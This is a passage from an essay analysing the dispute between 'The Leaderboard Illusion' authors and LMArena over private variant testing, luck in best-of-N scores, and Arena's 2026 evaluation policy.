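Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on LMArena's image leaderboard. This differs from the duplicate problem because the private variants don't appear in the ranking. Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result under any ranking rule, as it can in Epoch AI's index.

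To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. These scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. It also disputes a simulation in which testing many variants raised the best score by as much as 100 points, arguing that the size of the gain came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note which sets out LMArena's objections, adds that the simulation mixes lucky scores with real differences between variants, and that finding the best variant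 is part of what a benchmark is for.

The two sides' figures for luck may be consistent, because the effect of luck depends on the margin of error. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points by chance. LMArena's figure of 11 points corresponds to a margin of about 10, which is plausible with more votes. Even 11 points could move a model past several close competitors, but I agree with LMArena that the 100-point figure does not measure luck.

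A real improvement on LMArena may not make a model better in general. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena, now called Arena, sells evaluations to developers. That business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

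Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score permanently and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. If a developer releases a model that it tested anonymously, the score is preliminary until the model has enough new votes. If a model gets a score before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

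New votes work well to correct for luck, because they don't depend on which variant happened to score well earlier. They work best if the old votes no longer count. If a model keeps 3,000 old votes and gains 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the lucky gain remains. But new votes can't remove the advantage of choosing, from many variants, the one that best suits Arena's users.
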